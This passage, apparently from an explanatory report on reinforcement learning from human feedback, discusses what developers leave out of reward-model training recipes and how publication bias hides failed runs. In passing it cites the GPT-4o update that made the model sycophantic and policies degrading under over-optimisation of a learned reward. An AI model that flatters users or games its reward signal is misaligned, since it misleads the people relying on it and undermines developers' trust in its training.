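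None of these developers reports a minimum score that the reward model had to reach before training could start. Ouyang and colleagues provide the most detail, including the reward model's accuracy, how often labelers agreed and which learning rates made PPO fail. Guo and colleagues give the size of the training data and the settings for their reward models, but not the accuracy. They also don't explain why they chose 400 steps. OpenAI gives neither the weight of the thumbs-based reward nor the rate of sycophancy before and after the update.

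Published recipes are also a selected sample, because developers mostly describe the runs that worked. Verma makes this point about the whole field, noting that the share of papers with positive results has climbed towards 90%. If ten teams trained for 2,000 steps against a learned reward, eight of the policies got worse and only the other two teams published, readers would see two successes and no failures. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure in detail after millions of people had used the model, but a similar failure caught before launch might never become public.
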